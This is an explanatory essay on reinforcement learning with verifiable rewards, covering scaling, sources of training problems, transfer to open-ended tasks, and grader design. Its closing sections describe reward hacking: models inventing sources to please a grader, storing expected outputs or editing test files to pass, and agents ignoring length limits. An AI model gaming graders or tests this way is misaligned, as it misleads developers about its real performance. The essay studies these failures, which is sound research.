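*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) also shows the effect of answer length. When the developers raised the limit on a 7-billion-parameter model's answers from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, its AIME accuracy rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps and then levelled off. Raising the limit to 24,000 and 32,000 tokens produced a similar pattern. This fits Ord's point that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer thinking.

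The S-curve may not describe larger runs. Meta reported in April 2026 that training scores for its model Muse Spark rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-curve and a logarithmic curve to the first 200 steps of two runs and could barely tell the fits apart. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while the run on mathematics and programming bent towards a plateau. Either curve can fit well over a limited range, so a steady logarithmic gain does not prove that the ceiling is far away.

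Khatri and colleagues' ceiling also applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. They scaled up compute by training repeatedly on the same 52,000 or so problems. They did not test how far the ceiling would rise with ten times as many problems, which matters more to anyone hoping to replace pretraining data. A better base model would also raise the ceiling, but that brings back the dependence on pretraining.

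### Where the problems come from

Published training sets are small. *DeepSeek-R1* lists about 88,000 questions for reinforcement learning, excluding those scored by learned models of human preference. These include 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The mathematics questions average 122 tokens, so together they contain about 3 million tokens, compared with trillions for pretraining.

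Developers can reuse a small set of problems many times, but not indefinitely. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the model had gone through its 2,000 problems about ten times by step 150 and about 29 times by step 450. Over those last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on new ones, so the model was increasingly learning those particular problems. R1-Zero went through its roughly 200,000 questions only 1.6 times. If about ten passes were also the useful limit for R1-Zero, DeepSeek could have trained it about six times longer on the same questions, a smaller increase than the one from o1 to o3. That limit is only a rough guide because it comes from a small model and a very small problem set. Developers can also spend compute on longer answers or more attempts per pass, but a hundredfold increase in compute would probably require many more problems.

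New problems are hard to produce mainly because each needs a dependable check. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites that do not publish their test cases. It had an older model write programs to generate candidate tests, used correct submissions to discard invalid tests, and kept the tests that caught incorrect submissions. The procedure is largely automatic, but it relies on problems and solutions that people had already written. The bug-fixing tasks similarly came from real software projects, with tests for the code. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to verify. Proof checkers remove that obstacle when the model writes its proofs in a formal language. Where no archive of problems and tests exists, a developer has to build both, along with any software the model needs to use.

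Programs can generate some kinds of problems without limit, but this does not guarantee an unlimited training signal. Agashe and colleagues used generators that produce endless lists of words to sort or spell backwards. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to spell words backwards with 96% accuracy under ordinary GRPO. At that rate, more than half of all groups of 16 answers are entirely correct and so provide no training signal. The developer can ask for longer words, but the model then only gets better at spelling those backwards.

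In self-play, the model tries to invent more varied tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes and solves small programming puzzles. It writes a program and an input, and the system runs the program to find the output. The system rejects programs that don't run, are unsafe or give different results each time. It can turn each valid program, with its inputs and outputs, into three kinds of puzzle: predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The model earns a reward for proposing puzzles it can solve only some of the time, which keeps their difficulty in the range where GRPO works. This method needs no human-written problems after pretraining, and the answers are reliable because they come from running the code.

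R-Zero, another method from 2025, extends the idea to questions that a computer can't settle by running a program. It rewards one copy of a model for writing questions that a second copy answers inconsistently. The second copy then trains on those questions, treating its own most common answer as correct. This removes the need for an outside verifier, but the most common answer is more likely to be wrong on harder questions, and training then reinforces the mistake.

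Checking puzzles by running code avoids that problem but doesn't show whether the puzzles are worth solving. A language model can keep making its puzzles harder without making them more like the work people want it to do, whereas AlphaZero only had to get better at the game it was playing.

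## Do the gains carry over to work that cannot be checked automatically?

No program can reliably check whether a business plan is sound or an explanation is clear. RLVR could still improve both in two ways. One is transfer, in which a model trained on mathematics and code also gets better at other work. The other is extension, in which developers find ways to grade that other work automatically and train models on it directly.

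In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner argued in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that AI could keep advancing rapidly only if automatic checking extended quite well to more kinds of work, or gains transferred quite well to work that can't be checked automatically, or both. She guessed that automatic checking would reach a small share of useful work, and that transfer would be strong enough for models to learn much of the rest from small hand-made datasets, perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples per field.

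Toner also pointed out that a question can have a definite answer that is hard to check. For example, finding out whether a chemical reaction will produce a certain substance takes a laboratory experiment. A request for a poem has no single right answer, but a program can easily check that the poem has the required length and contains certain words.

### What mathematics training does for other skills

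Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of one base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each. They varied only the prompts and the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with the known correct answer, or from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score a whole response without access to a correct answer.

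| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) | Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 45.5 | 73.7 |
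| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 79.4 |

RLVR on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming, and more than doubled the score on open-ended requests. The score on GPQA, the science benchmark, did not change, but this means little because GPQA has only 198 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. The same run had scored 47.5 on GPQA after five passes through the prompts and 45.0 after ten.

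Part of the jump on Arena-Hard probably comes from learning to finish an answer rather than from transfer. Base models have not learned to respond to requests, and 25.6% of this model's replies ran on until they hit the 4,096-token limit. After RLVR on mathematics, only 3.2% did. The programming scores have a similar problem. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 32.9 on HumanEval, far below a smaller model from the same family, and 87.2 after training on mathematics. The larger model was probably not that much worse at programming to begin with, so presenting code in a usable form must account for much of its gain.

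The test is cleaner with a model that already follows instructions. Yin and colleagues applied the same mathematics training to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and its Arena-Hard score rose only from 26.0 to 27.2. Its programming score rose by less than two points. But its MATH500 score rose only 3.2 points, so there was also less improvement in mathematics to transfer.

The Arena-Hard score depends heavily on which model is the judge. The judge compares each reply with one from an early version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the share of comparisons won. The mathematics-trained model scored 64.2 with the original judge but 32.8 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini did not score the base model, so nobody knows how much of the original 38-point gain would remain under that judge. Both judges ranked the chat-trained model above the two trained with a verifier. Such scores are therefore more useful for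 ranking models than for measuring improvement, and even the ranking reflects the judge models' preferences.

Yin and colleagues attribute the verifier-trained models' lower scores to the verifier, which checks the final answer and ignores the other qualities that matter in an open-ended reply. Training on more checkable questions doesn't seem to make up for this. The model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems scored almost the same on Arena-Hard as General-Reasoner-4B (65.0), which other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from many subjects. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was still weak at writing after a much larger training run.

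The results also raise doubts about what the mathematics training taught. Training on chat requests raised MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, although only 4.4% of the requests concerned mathematics or statistics. Training on just 1,000 chat requests produced most of the gain. These runs seem mostly to have brought out abilities from pretraining, and many of the pass@k experiments on small models suggested the same. The runs took only about three hours on eight GPUs, so they are poor evidence about habits that a model might learn only in a very long run.

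### Why some researchers expect more transfer

The argument for broad transfer is that models learn reasoning habits that are useful in many kinds of work. Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize* predicted in January 2025 that reasoning models would improve well beyond mathematics and code, because working step by step helps a model manage complexity. Toner's examples were noticing a mistake and backtracking, and breaking a problem into parts. Both should help with a legal brief as much as with an equation. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that reinforcement learning already generalizes in practice. Millidge thought it unlikely that models would stay excellent in training environments but disappointing outside them.

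In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, calls it a common misconception that models generalize perfectly across tasks. In his view, a skill learned in one subject carries over to others that need it, so a model that does well in mathematics competitions will probably do well in programming competitions too. But a competition problem states everything the solver needs, whereas a consultant has to work out what the client wants and which information is missing. One skill can even interfere with another. For example, a model that follows explicit instructions very closely may edit the wrong file when the user mistypes a filename, where a person would notice the mistake.

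Dubois also said that OpenAI moved from competition problems to real-world work by applying the methods it had developed for verifiable rewards to other kinds of tasks, choosing which fields to prioritise and collecting data for them. This mostly extends the training to new fields rather than relying on transfer from mathematics and code. If that transfer were strong enough, OpenAI would not need to proceed field by field.

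The most impressive results of 2026 do little to answer this question because they came largely from work with a verifier. Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that in August an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results with proofs that others could check independently. Dubois said that by about December 2025 OpenAI's models had become reliable enough to do a significant part of the company's own work, especially coding, where tests can catch many errors. He also reported huge improvements in cybersecurity, where a developer can immediately test whether a vulnerability is real. A website is harder to grade because many different designs would be fine.

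Epoch AI's essay predicted a similar pattern in early 2025. It gave about a 3 in 5 chance that AI would surpass top mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027, and it expected reliable computer-use agents to arrive significantly later than strong reasoning models.

### Tasks that allow many attempts

A program can often check whether an agent operating a computer has succeeded, for example by ordering the right item. Yet in June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, asked why progress in computer use had been so much slower than in programming. He argued that fast progress also requires a task to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel and reset each one to the same starting point. A thousand agents can each work on a programming task in an identical copy of the software, but Amazon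 would block a thousand agents that tried the same checkout on its site.

GRPO needs such resets because it compares several attempts at the same problem. Yin and colleagues used another algorithm, PPO, which can learn from a single attempt at each prompt, but training on 5,000 prompts still took about 61,000 attempts. Nobody can fight an election or argue a court case that many times, and each result may take months or years.

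Developers can get around this for computer use by building copies of common websites and applications. Patel expects fast progress once AI systems can write accurate copies themselves. Developers can't copy an electorate or a market in the same way, so for work that depends on these they have to hope that skills learned on other tasks transfer. Patel considers it an open question whether RLVR transfers that well. As a sign that it may not, he cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models can get worse when they handle longer contexts than they trained on. Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into this, and he probably is, since a limit on context length need not limit planning or judgement.

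### Is there a growing chasm?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Its evidence is an experiment from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways.

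AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. The agents' own automated reviews included many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. They also ignored strict length limits and spent less than half of their budget for model use.

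Two papers from one point in time can reveal a gap, but they can't show that it is growing. The organisers acknowledge that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the failures also have little to do with a missing verifier, since a program can easily check a paper's length or an agent's spending, and developers could train against those mistakes. Poor judgement about which ideas to abandon is a more serious problem for RLVR, because recognising it here took experts who had spent months on the same question.

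*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* points out that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that researchers can specify precisely and grade automatically, so these benchmarks can't resolve the dispute. The rise in ECI scores is therefore mostly evidence about checkable work. Arvind Narayanan thinks the outside world limits the speed of AI progress, but he said in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that significant generalization from games to more open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view.

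### Building graders for other work

If transfer is limited, developers have to grade open-ended work directly. The most flexible grader is a second language model, which can assess almost any answer. A single overall score from that model may reflect its biases, so developers can give it a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain.

For a legal question, an expert might allot four points for identifying the relevant law, three for applying it to the facts, two for dealing with the best counterargument and one for a clear conclusion. The model in training writes several answers. The grader decides which criteria each answer meets, and a program adds up the points and divides by ten. If four answers score 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, GRPO gives the best answer a weight of +1.41, the worst −1.41 and the other two zero. It then adjusts the model just as it would after a mathematics problem.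 Because scores can be partial, training wastes fewer groups on ties than it would with a pass-or-fail check.

Yin and colleagues' reward model is simpler, giving one overall score without a rubric, but their experiment shows how much a learned grader can add. On the questions from many subjects, replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the Arena-Hard score from 65.9 to 73.7. Training on chat requests, which the verifier could not have graded, raised it to 79.4. Changing the reward made little difference on competition mathematics, presumably because correct answers there differ little in quality. On AlpacaEval 2, another chat test, the score rose from 34.8 with 1,000 chat prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, with no sign of levelling off. The larger sets also got more training steps, so extra compute may explain some of that increase.

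The same experiment is a small test of Toner's guess. If training on checkable tasks prepares a model to learn other work from little data, then chat training should work better after RLVR on mathematics. The results were mixed. The model that trained on mathematics first scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 79.4 for chat training alone, but 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 61.2. This is only weak evidence, because answering chat requests is very different from running a business.

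Extending reinforcement learning to this kind of work also makes it depend on people again. The reward model was trained on a large set of human preferences, and writing a good rubric takes someone who knows the field. A grader can then score any number of answers, so the same human effort supports much more training than it does in pretraining. But Dubois said that OpenAI's main constraints in new fields were collecting the right data and finding people with the expertise to work on a problem. As models overtake most specialists, fewer people can judge their work.

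Users could do some of the grading. Patel imagines an AI that works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or down from them. After a thumbs up, the developer could use on-policy self-distillation. A copy of the model that still has the week's work in its context acts as the teacher, and training adjusts the ordinary model to match its predictions without that context. This gives feedback on every token and needs no verifier. But as of June 2026, Patel had not yet seen models learn different things from different users this way.

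### Answers that satisfy the grader

A grader that is good enough to rate finished work may be too inaccurate to train against. Suppose one answer in ten is good, and the grader accepts 90% of the good answers and the 5% of bad ones that cite impressive but invented sources. Then a third of the accepted answers are bad. Training makes all the accepted answers more likely, and inventing sources is easier to learn than careful analysis. The model may therefore invent sources more often as training continues, so its average reward rises while its work gets worse.

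Better graders reduce the problem, but good grading can take a lot of work. People can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce, as Toner notes of logo design. But an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, as Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A grader that skips the fact-checking won't penalise the model for making things up.

Yin and colleagues' results give some reason for caution. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat-trained model's typical reply was 729 tokens long, compared with about 440 for the models trained with a verifier. Length and formatting explain little of its lead over the mathematics-trained model on Arena-Hard, which was still 14 points after correcting for both. But the lead shrank from 15 points to 8 with the second judge, so part of it may reflect preferences that the reward model and the first judge shared. The training runs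 were also short, and a longer run would give a model more opportunity to exploit the grader. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits this exploitation but also how much the model can learn.

Exact checks can fail too, because they usually cover only part of what the developer wants. A program can pass its tests by storing the expected outputs, or by changing the test files if the training environment allows it. On a question with four options, a random guess earns the full reward a quarter of the time. A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended theorem.

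Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a case in which a reward computed by programs rose for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. When a model exploits a reward made up of several parts, Verma advises making the reward depend on whether the answer is correct. For open-ended work, developers lack the dependable check of correctness that this fix requires.
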